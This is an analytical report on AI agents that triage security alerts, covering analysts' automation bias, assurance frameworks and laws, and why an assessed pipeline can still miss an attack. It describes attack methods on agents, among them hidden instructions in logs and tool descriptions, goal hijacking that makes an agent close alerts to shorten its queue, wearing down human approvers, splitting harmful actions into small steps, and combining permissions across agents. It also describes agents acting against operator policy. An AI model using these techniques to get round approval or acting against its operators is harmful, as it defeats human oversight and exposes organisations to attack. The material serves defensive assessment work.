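Bono argues that analysts should not review "not malicious" verdicts at all. Analysts tend to agree with these verdicts, so reviewing them takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

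The trial's figures allow a rough check of this argument. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are attacks, about the same share as in Bono's original sample. An agent with 80% precision and recall flags 120 emails, 96 of them attacks. It dismisses the other 880, including the remaining 24 attacks.

| Review of the 880 dismissed emails | Attacks recovered (of 24) | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst time |
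|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst sees the verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Analyst does not see the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

(Bono's paper labels the times per email as seconds, but they match the session totals only as minutes.)

Reviewers could check the 120 flagged emails in less than six hours and would confirm about 84 attacks. They would find roughly 30 times as many attacks per hour as they would by reviewing dismissed emails, so a team that can't review everything should start with the flagged ones.

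Analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of the planted misses. This took about two hours per attack in this example, and that time is well spent if one of those emails would have let an attacker into the network. If analysts agree too readily with a verdict, the team could hide the verdict and keep the review. Closing the emails automatically removes the human check where the agent's misses occur, and the team may never learn how many there are. A survey of research on alert screening, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

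Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are harmless in most organisations, so few reports would reach an analyst. A preview version also closes some cloud and identity alerts, which the trial did not cover. The performance measures listed in Microsoft's documentation (daily activity, average time to triage and computing capacity used) would not reveal a missed attack.

### Corrections in daily work

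Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied human review in a university's security operations centre. Six experienced analysts used an agent on 108 real tickets. The agent gathered evidence and drafted a report, and the analysts made the final decision. They reused at least part of the draft in 91% of tickets but kept the agent's verdict in only 67%.

Nearly all of the analysts' corrections moved towards "benign". Of the agent's 40 "uncertain" verdicts, analysts changed 26 to "benign" and only two to "malicious". All seven outright reversals went from "malicious" to "benign". The published counts imply that analysts changed none of the agent's 38 "benign" verdicts. Analysts also removed the recommended action from 34 reports and never added one.

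Many of these corrections were probably right. For example, 15 of the 26 uncertain alerts concerned a type of network tunnel that students at the university often set up, which the agent had no way of knowing. But the study provides no evidence that the analysts caught missed attacks. Nobody independently rechecked the 38 benign verdicts, so some could have been wrong.

Banstola and colleagues believe their findings ease concerns about overtrust. Analysts disagreed with the agent, and one caught an invented web domain by asking where it had come from. Analysts also hardly used the agent until it attached screenshots of each tool's results. Screenshots make invented results easier to spot, but a screenshot of an empty search looks just as convincing if the agent searched the wrong place or the wrong hour. Analysts sent the agent a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets.

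Other practitioners are less confident. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. As these practitioners delegated more work to language models, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks they might miss by relying too heavily on the models.

### Whether analysts can justify a verdict

A team might ask reviewers to write down their reasons, to show that they checked the evidence. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well analysts do this without AI. Twelve analysts had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own operations centre and explain each decision.

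The analysts judged 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%) but gave a correct reason for only 22 of these (37%). They gave no reason for three of the 60, so 39% of the reasons they did give for these cases were correct. In one case involving ordinary activity by software developers, 11 analysts recognised the false alarm but only one could explain why it was false. Others repeated the alert's name or wrote that the system had blocked the activity. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations.

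The analysts also made mistakes about real threats. Two of the six cases were genuine, and 4 of the 23 answers about them were wrong. The study is small, and some analysts may have understood a case but explained it badly under time pressure. Moosmann and colleagues also marked vague answers as incorrect, after telling the analysts to be specific.

When an agent drafts the written reasons, they are even weaker evidence that anyone checked. In the university study, analysts used the agent's text word for word in 35 of the 108 tickets. A vague explanation from a person might have prompted a colleague to look again, but an agent's draft can sound thorough even if nobody has checked it.

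### Deciding first and other remedies

Experienced reviewers are less prone to automation bias but not immune. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Bono's participants were professionals doing familiar work for performance pay, so his result suggests that expertise and incentives are not enough.

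Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the agent's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, this kind of measure reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it cites a study of 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer than the others. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw AI advice after making an initial estimate reversed their judgement in 67 of 560 assessments. In 38 of those, they replaced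 a correct answer with a wrong one.

In a trial with 70 clinicians, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and Chen) found that it made little difference to average accuracy whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% using traditional resources. However, averages like these can hide what happens when the AI is wrong.

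Warnings about individual cases are another promising remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The individual ratings may have mattered more than the general figure, since Bono's aware group knew the agent's average accuracy and still missed 46% of the planted attacks. But the ratings would not help with an attack that fools all the models.

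A team that can't review every dismissal can mix a random sample of dismissed emails into the analysts' ordinary queue, with the agent's verdicts hidden. In the example of 1,000 reported emails, a sample of 100 dismissed emails would contain about three attacks. At the control group's rates, analysts would catch two of these and also call about 34 harmless emails malicious. The team would then need a second, more thorough check to separate the attacks from the false alarms before it could estimate how many attacks the agent misses.

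## What current frameworks and laws require

The assurance frameworks that apply to an organisation determine whether anyone outside its security team asks how many attacks its agent misses. Suppose an organisation runs the reference pipeline and claims that it misses at most 5% of attacks. Under most frameworks, an assessor looks at how the organisation manages the system, and sees evidence about the miss rate only if the organisation has chosen to measure it.

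### Which documents are binding

Most of these documents are voluntary. Several come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes standards and guidance but doesn't regulate companies.

| Document | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 | Organisations that want a certificate or have promised one to customers |
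| SOC 2 | Service companies whose customers demand a report |
| Threat catalogues from OWASP, MITRE and Microsoft | Nobody |
| Joint guidance on agents from six government agencies | Nobody |
| NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls | US federal agencies, and some of their suppliers through contracts |
| EU AI Act | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU, though most of its detailed duties cover only high-risk systems |

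A contract can make a voluntary document obligatory. If a bank buys alert triage only from suppliers with a SOC 2 report, a supplier has to complete the audit to win the work.

### NIST's risk guidance

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework groups its recommendations under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose and setting, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to the risks found. NIST issues no certificate. An organisation compares its own records with the framework's recommended outcomes, or pays a consultant to do so.

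Two outcomes under Measure come close to the 5% claim. Under the first, the organisation should measure the system's performance in conditions similar to those where it will be used. Under the second, it should show that the system is valid and reliable and document the limits of that finding. Replaying known attacks through the whole pipeline would provide good evidence for both. But the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so a reported miss rate of 20% could satisfy it as well as one of 2%.

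The 2024 generative AI profile adds 12 risks that generative models create or worsen, including invented facts, prompt injection, data poisoning, automation bias and problems with components from other suppliers. For the reference pipeline, an assessor could look for injection test results and records of where the documents in the knowledge base came from. The profile focuses on models and their output, with much less on agents that act or work in teams.

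On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The diagram accompanying the draft shows the same four functions.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". The renamed projects still cover ordinary chatbots, classifiers and agents.

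### Management standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and ISO/IEC 27001 is the older equivalent for information security. Under both, auditors certify a management system, meaning the organisation's policies, responsibilities and regular reviews. They don't certify the AI system itself. An audit usually works as follows:

1. The auditors read the documents. These include the scope of the certificate, the risk assessment and a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls that the organisation uses and its reasons for leaving others out.
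2. They interview staff and sample records to check that the organisation follows its own processes.
3. If they find no serious gaps, the certification body issues a certificate, normally for three years, and auditors return each year for a shorter check.

Evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 includes an assessment of the AI system's possible effects on people, test records, event logs, information about where the data came from, and agreements that divide responsibility with suppliers. The auditors would check that the organisation had set criteria for testing its triage agent and had applied them. If one criterion was a 5% miss rate, they would expect to see the result. If the organisation had only required the agent to answer within a minute, a record of response times could be enough.

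ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls for several conditions that verdicts depend on, including access rights, logging, supplier security and clock synchronisation. An auditor might therefore notice a file server with a slow clock, but the standard has little to do with the verdicts themselves.

The scope of a certification can matter more than having the certificate. If a company certifies its customer database but leaves out its security operations centre, the auditors never look at the centre's triage agent.

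### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is an audit for companies that provide services to other companies, such as an outside firm that triages a customer's alerts. Independent accountants conduct it using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every audit must cover security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional.

A Type 1 report covers whether the company had suitable controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Suppose a control requires an analyst to approve every server isolation. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 25 isolations from the past year and look for an approval record for each. An approval that took two seconds would count the same as one that followed a careful check.

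Processing integrity is the category closest to verdict quality, because it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. However, companies can leave this category out, and those that include it define what accurate processing means for their own service.

A SOC 2 report gives customers more detail than an ISO certificate. It describes the auditor's tests and lists the exceptions, so a customer could learn that 3 of the 25 isolations had no approval record.

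### Threat catalogues

Security teams use threat catalogues to find weaknesses they might otherwise overlook. A team goes through the entries, decides which threats could occur in its own system and records what would prevent or detect each one. There is no formal assessment. The evidence is this record, called a threat model, and the results of any attacks the team has simulated.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and cascading failures. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Both deal mainly with attackers, so a team that relied on them alone might overlook failures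 that no attacker caused.

In June 2026, Microsoft added seven failure modes to a catalogue it first published in April 2025. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* bases the changes on a year of work by its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. The last column of the table below applies each failure mode to alert triage.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example in alert triage |
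|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component adds plain-language instructions without altering any program | A supplier's prompt template makes the agent ignore alerts about one address |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | An agent that should investigate alerts starts closing them to shorten the queue |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims an identity or permissions that it lacks, and the coordinator doesn't check | A compromised triage agent poses as the response agent and has a server isolated |
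| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Text or images on a screen manipulate an agent that works through a graphical interface | A suspicious web page contains instructions too small for a person to read |
| Session context contamination | Data that arrives early in a session biases later steps | An early log entry presents the attacker's address as the company's own scanner |
| MCP or plugin abuse | A malicious server uses its tool descriptions to change how the agent uses other tools | Connecting a file-lookup tool changes how the agent searches the SIEM |
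| Capability or architecture disclosure | An agent reveals its tools, prompts or approval rules | An automatic reply to an email reveals which actions need no approval |

The red team succeeded most consistently at getting past human approval. Its members wore reviewers down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. Several attacks needed no human involvement after someone had started the agent, and ended in stolen data or access to more machines. Microsoft describes how often the problems occurred only in words such as "very high frequency", so readers can use the findings to rank the problems but not to estimate their rates.

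Microsoft recommends generating each approval request from the tool call instead of from the agent's description. The analyst would then see the server's name and the exact action before approving the accounting server's isolation, even if the agent had called it routine containment. Microsoft calls the catalogue "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", so a company can't properly claim to comply with it.

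### Sixteen frameworks compared

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), written in response to a request for information from NIST, compares how well 16 frameworks cover threats to teams of agents.

A generative model first suggested about 1,700 candidate threats, based on a long technical description of multi-agent systems. A specialist with an industry certificate then reviewed them. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories. One threat concerns approval systems that carry out an action automatically if nobody responds in time. An attacker could exploit this by submitting a request on a Friday, just before the reviewers leave.

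Nguyen and colleagues then scored every framework on every threat using a three-point scale, and considered an average of 2 the minimum acceptable. Non-determinism scored lowest, averaging 1.231 across the 16 frameworks. A triage agent shows non-determinism when it escalates an alert in one run and dismisses the same alert in the next. Data leakage scored second lowest, at 1.340.

The scale presumably runs from 1 to 3, since 2 would otherwise be the top mark. Each score above the lowest adds at least 1 to the total, so at most 23.1% of the scores for non-determinism can be above the lowest. This means frameworks received the lowest possible score at least 77% of the time for threats in this category, and at least 66% of the time for data leakage.

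OWASP's work on agents had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. A generative AI toolkit from the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had the highest coverage of threats that arise during development and operation. Five of the threats had no coverage in any framework.

The 65.3% figure is hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues also found that no framework achieved majority coverage of any single category. If OWASP covered 65.3% of all the threats, it would have to cover more than half in at least one category. The two results are compatible if the percentage is the average score divided by the maximum:

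0.653 × 3 ≈ 1.96

This is just under the minimum of 2. But on such a scale, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. Measured from zero, OWASP's coverage would be about 48%:

(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) ≈ 0.48

Even then, OWASP's score would have to be just below 2 in nearly every category, which seems unlikely. The ranking and the weakest categories are therefore more useful than the percentage.

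The comparison has other limits. A model proposed the threats, and each counts equally, however rare or harmless. The list also leaves out threats that affect single-agent and multi-agent systems in the same way, so a framework could score badly and still help against ordinary prompt injection. The scores measure what a framework's text covers, not how much risk an organisation removes by following it.

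### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST has several projects that could fill these gaps, but none had produced a final set of controls for agents by late 2026.

The project with the most potential legal force is a set of overlays for SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a standard baseline. Federal agencies already have to use the SP 800-53 catalogue, so an overlay for AI agents would give their auditors specific controls to check.

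In its August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and multi-agent systems. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as a program that scores transactions for fraud. When NIST updated the project's page on 20 October, that outline was still the only draft overlay available, and the two for agents remained "proposed use cases". An auditor examining a triage agent at a federal agency therefore has to work from the general catalogue.

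Another project applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used set of security goals, to AI. It is especially relevant to security operations centres because it covers the use of AI in cyber defence as well as attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January. It planned an initial public draft for 2026. In mid-November, after three working sessions in the spring, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

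Standards for agents are also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, combines voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research into how agents prove their identity. Booth (2026) continued the identity work in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary and sets no requirements.

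One finished document deals with incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices, such as securing the monitors that watch an agent, keeping evidence and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

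The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions against its operator's policies or controls, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. If a hidden instruction in a log made an agent isolate a server, this would not count, because the instruction came from an attacker. Wrongly dismissing an alert would not normally count either, since deciding whether to dismiss alerts is the agent's job.

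### Joint guidance from six agencies

The most direct government advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many security agents already in use, because triage is high-risk and involves sensitive logs.

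Much of the other advice concerns permissions and approval:

- The people who design or operate the system decide which actions need human approval, and the agent never makes that decision.
- A person approves any action with a high impact, such as resetting a system or deleting important records.
- Agents have no write access to logs, and any request to delete logs waits for a person's approval.
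- The system checks an agent's permission each time it acts, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date.

One of the agencies' examples shows why they single out logs. An organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee has no authority over the firewall.

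Some of the agencies' recommendations need care in a security operations centre. They advise filtering and sanitising everything an agent reads, but this can delete evidence of an attack. They also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, which adds little protection if the agents share a model.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that current methods for evaluating agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly represent real use. They also warn that MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models may miss attacks unique to agents. Because many risks arise from interactions between components, they say that analysing each component separately is not enough. They instead recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which traces how a system can cause harm even when every part works as intended.

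The guidance has no pass mark and no certificate. An organisation could use a list of each agent's permissions, records of approvals and the results of simulated attacks to show that it had followed the guidance, but the guidance alone does not lead any regulator to check these documents.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers security agents

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation and design the system to record events automatically. People must be able to oversee the system and stay aware of automation bias. The provider also has to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

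These duties would produce useful evidence about a triage agent, although the Act sets no maximum miss rate. The human oversight duty probably does not apply to most such agents, but writers on AI in security often assume that it does.

A system can be high-risk under the Act because Annex III lists its use. One entry covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from this group, so a triage agent used only for security at a water company would probably not qualify. The recital gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of the safety components it covers.

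The exclusion is limited because it appears in a recital. Recitals help interpret a law, but they are not binding in themselves and cannot override its articles. The word "solely" also narrows the exclusion. If the water company's agent investigated suspicious logins and also watched for dangerous pressure, the recital would no longer exclude it.

The articles are also open to interpretation. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A security agent that could shut down a water company's pumps might meet the second condition, whatever its purpose. Recital 55 suggests that it would not qualify, and a court might have to resolve the conflict.

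The part of the definition that depends on purpose relies heavily on the provider's own description. The European Union's Omnibus explains that the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and that functions such as user assistance or performance optimisation do not on their own count as safety functions.

A security agent that scores employees as possible insider threats might be high-risk even if it has no connection to infrastructure, because Annex III also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Recital 55 would not change this, because it concerns only safety components.

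The Act has separate rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. According to the European Commission, such a system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess the conformity of the product or system. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a document in which the Commission expected AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk. The new definition may have changed that reading. Even if it hasn't, the reading concerns software built into a device, whereas an agent that reads a company's SIEM is usually a separate service.

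Even high-risk systems have more time to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

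Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. It may be hard to decide whether giving a security agent a new model or an additional tool counts as such a change.

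## Why an assessed system can still fail

An organisation can meet every framework that applies to it and still dismiss a real attack. This invented case returns to the accounting server and takes one alert through the whole reference pipeline:

1. At two in the morning, an intruder runs a disguised command on the server, and a detection rule raises an alert.
2. The sensor that records which program started which on that server stopped sending records nine days ago, after a software update. The SIEM still accepts searches for those records and returns an empty list.
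3. Retrieval finds a note that a backup job runs on the server every night at two. The note was true until the organisation moved the backup last spring.
4. The investigating agent searches for the program that started the command, finds nothing, reads the note and proposes the verdict "benign".
5. The reviewing agent reads the same note and the same empty result, and agrees.
6. The system closes the alert. Its rules involve a person only when the agents disagree or suspect an attack.

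Nobody has tampered with the AI system. An assessor's file on this pipeline might contain the following items, and all of them could be satisfactory.

| On file | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of log sources | The organisation connected the accounting server to the SIEM | Whether records still arrive |
| Access list for the knowledge base | Only three employees can edit it | Whether their notes are still true |
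| Test report on the investigating agent | The agent missed 4% of attacks in a test | How it performs with missing logs and outdated notes |
| Review records | A second agent reviewed every dismissal | Whether it had any evidence of its own |
| Permission list | The agents can close alerts but can't isolate servers | Whether they close the right alerts |
| Activity log | Every search, document and verdict | Which of these led to the dismissal |

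### Testing the parts separately

Each part of the pipeline did roughly what its own test would require. The SIEM returned the records it held, retrieval found a relevant note, and both agents gave a plausible verdict on the evidence they had. The attack got through because the note was outdated and the log that would have contradicted it was missing.

An assessor can't work out from separate test results how often parts will fail together. Suppose the investigating agent and the reviewing agent each miss 20% of attacks, and the system dismisses an attack only when both miss it. The share q that gets past both must satisfy:

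max(0, 0.20 + 0.20 − 1) ≤ q ≤ 0.20

The true figure could therefore be anything from 0% to 20%, and shared causes such as the note push it towards 20%.

A similar problem arises when several parts all have to work. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give a lower bound for three safety layers that work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

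P(all three work) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three layers each work 95% of the time, the whole system is guaranteed to work at least 85% of the time. The exact figure is the first layer's success rate, multiplied by the second layer's rate when the first has worked, and by the third layer's rate when both have worked. An assessor needs results from the connected layers to measure these rates. The method covers single agents, and Bensalem and colleagues call its extension to multi-agent systems "the most important unfinished business" in the field.

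Experiments also show that a model's safety depends on the software around it. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions, tools and permissions. All 20 combinations were run on the same 328 office tasks, each containing planted malicious content. Agents did something unsafe in 68.0% of the 6,560 runs. That rate should not be expected in daily use, because every task contained an attack and the researchers added no defences. But the results varied with the pairing of model and harness, so a test of the model alone is not enough to infer that the whole agent is safe.

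Frameworks that check controls one at a time, such as SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, are the most exposed to this problem. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is less exposed because it calls for measuring performance in conditions similar to actual use. The joint guidance from six agencies warns against analysing components in isolation. Threat catalogues fall in between because some list failures between agents, but mostly those an attacker causes.

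### Results that go out of date

The test report in the case may have been accurate when the organisation produced it. Since then, staff have moved the backup and an update has stopped the sensor reporting. The supplier may also have replaced the model. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a change makes a tested claim false. The chance that the claim still holds after a year is 0.95^12, or about 54%.

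A new model needs new measurements even if the rest of the pipeline stays the same. In the three-layer design, the rules for each layer carry over, but Bensalem and colleagues say the probabilities must come from fresh records of the system at work. Results from another customer's system may not help either. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes an evidence ledger that allows no transfer between deployments, so a supplier's test on its own logs would not count as evidence about the accounting server.

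Researchers have paid little attention to how long such evidence stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. Of these, 105 were mainly about how agents behave, and only 14 were mainly about how long evidence stays valid. In 209, the system under study did not adapt. These counts measure the amount of published research on each subject, not its quality.

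This problem affects certificates and audit reports most, because they describe a past date or period and the auditors may not return for a year. An organisation's own rules might require a new test when engineers replace the model, but not when an employee edits a note. A threat model usually still applies after engineers replace the model, but not after they add a tool. The six agencies advise checking an agent's permission each time it acts, which avoids the problem, but only for permissions.

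### Recording that a control exists

The review records show that a second agent checked every dismissal. If an auditor picks 25 dismissals at random and finds a review for each, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 88.7% of all dismissals were reviewed. A lower rate would produce 25 out of 25 less than 5% of the time (0.887^25 ≈ 0.05). The sample doesn't show how many wrong dismissals the reviews reversed. In the case, the review had almost no chance of reversing the wrong dismissal.

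A control can make a system worse even when its records are perfect. Chain-of-Verification would satisfy a policy that required every agent to verify its verdict, but when Tsegai and colleagues tested it, its checking step introduced far more wrong verdicts than it corrected. A control can also reduce one type of error but not another. The Judge in their AIDA system reduced only false alarms, so an assessor would be wrong to record it as protection against misses.

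This weakness affects SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53 when assessors apply them to verdicts. Even a SOC 2 Type 2 audit of a review step may establish only that the review took place. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness unless the organisation's own criteria require a measured effect. The measurement outcomes in NIST's framework address results directly. Threat catalogues can also lead to a real test if the team simulates the attacks as well as documenting its defences.

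### What an average hides

A system can score well overall and still fail on many of the cases that matter. In Tsegai and colleagues' main test, Direct-Prompt missed 40.4% of attack alerts. But its F1 of 0.744 implies only about one false alarm, so it classified about 93% of all alerts correctly.

Even the miss rate is an average, and the rarest kinds of attack affect it least. AIDA's low miss rate depended on two large web scans, and outside them it missed four of five attack alerts. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, so performance on the rarest kinds of attack is also the hardest to measure.

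An average can hide induced misses in the same way. Suppose a test of 1,000 alerts includes ten attacks that contain a hidden instruction, and the agent obeys it in all ten. Its accuracy falls by one percentage point, but an attacker who discovered the instruction would use it in every attack.

The choice of test cases also matters. Zhou and colleagues delivered malicious content through six channels: the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, the agent's memory and an outside tool. The effect of the same kind of manipulation varied markedly by channel, so an agent that resists instructions in log entries might still follow them in a tool's description. Agents also completed the task in 4,344 (97%) of the 4,461 unsafe runs, so a test that measured only task completion would have counted nearly all of them as successes.

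An organisation can leave out the miss rate under any framework that lets it choose its own metric, including NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the processing integrity category of SOC 2. The EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems declare their accuracy and the metrics they used, so a buyer could notice the omission. Threat catalogues are better at covering misses that an attacker induces, because they list attacks individually, but they help little with rare attacks that an agent misses without being manipulated.

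### Logs that leave out the cause

After the intrusion, investigators would want to know whether the empty search or the note caused the dismissal. The activity log contains both, in order, but doesn't show how much either contributed. The agent's written explanation may cite the note, but that doesn't prove the cause, according to *HANSARD* (2026), a design for collecting evidence about agents' actions. *HANSARD* also notes that tamper-evident logging can prove that nobody altered the records, but not that they are complete.

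*HANSARD* cites a measure of responsibility that makes the difficulty clearer:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before a given fact made a difference. Suppose either the note or the empty search was enough for the agent to dismiss the alert. Removing the note alone changes nothing. If the sensor had also been working, removing the note would have changed the verdict, so k is 1 and the note's responsibility is 1/2. The same holds for the empty search. But if the agent needed both to dismiss the alert, k is 0 for each, and each has a responsibility of 1. The activity log would be identical in both cases because it records only what happened.

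Tools that trace an action to its source still make many mistakes. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions, such as where a value in a tool call came from. Its method has small open models compare the agent's action with an alternative, and measures which parts of the record affect the comparison most. It found the correct source for 64.5% of questions, against 60.4% for the best of the leading models it was compared with. Each question had only one correct source, whereas the dismissal in the case had two possible causes. The method also traces only the visible record, so even a correct answer doesn't establish what happened inside the model.

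An organisation could meet the logging requirements of ISO/IEC 27001, SP 800-53 and the EU AI Act's high-risk rules with the activity log in the case. That log is often enough to answer questions about permissions, because it shows which agent closed the alert and under which account. It is much less adequate for meeting requirements to explain a wrong verdict or learn from it.

### Yes-or-no evidence and statistical evidence

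To find out whether the investigating agent's account can isolate the accounting server, an assessor can read the settings or attempt the action. The answer is yes or no, and it stays the same until somebody changes the settings.

There is no such check for whether the agent reasons well. The same alert can produce different verdicts in different runs, and the next attack may not resemble any in the test. Suppose the agent misses 6 of 200 known attacks. The estimated miss rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%, so the test doesn't show whether the true rate is below, say, 5%. A larger test would narrow the interval, but the assessor would still need a limit to compare it with. The frameworks let the organisation set that limit, so it could choose 10% instead.

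Permissions can also fail in combination, but an assessor can check the combination. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents that each lack a forbidden ability can acquire it together. For example, one agent can read customers' records and another can send emails outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. A program can detect this as follows:

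1. It lists everything that the agents can do between them.
2. It applies every rule of the form "these abilities together give that one" and adds the results to the list.
3. It repeats this until nothing new appears, then looks for forbidden abilities.

The calculation is fast and gives a definite answer, provided the list of rules is complete. Such combinations are common. In 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, Spera found at least one step that needed several abilities at once in 42.6%. (Spera has a provisional patent on the method.)

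Other designs extend this kind of evidence to whole pipelines. *CONTINUITY* (2026) lets an agent gain authority only through a separately authenticated grant, and requires each approval to match the exact tool, target and parameters of the action that follows. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) lets a team trace a changed condition, such as a payment provider's new access policy, to every proof that relied on it. If a note changes, a team can't trace the effect on a 4% miss rate in the same way and would have to rerun the test.

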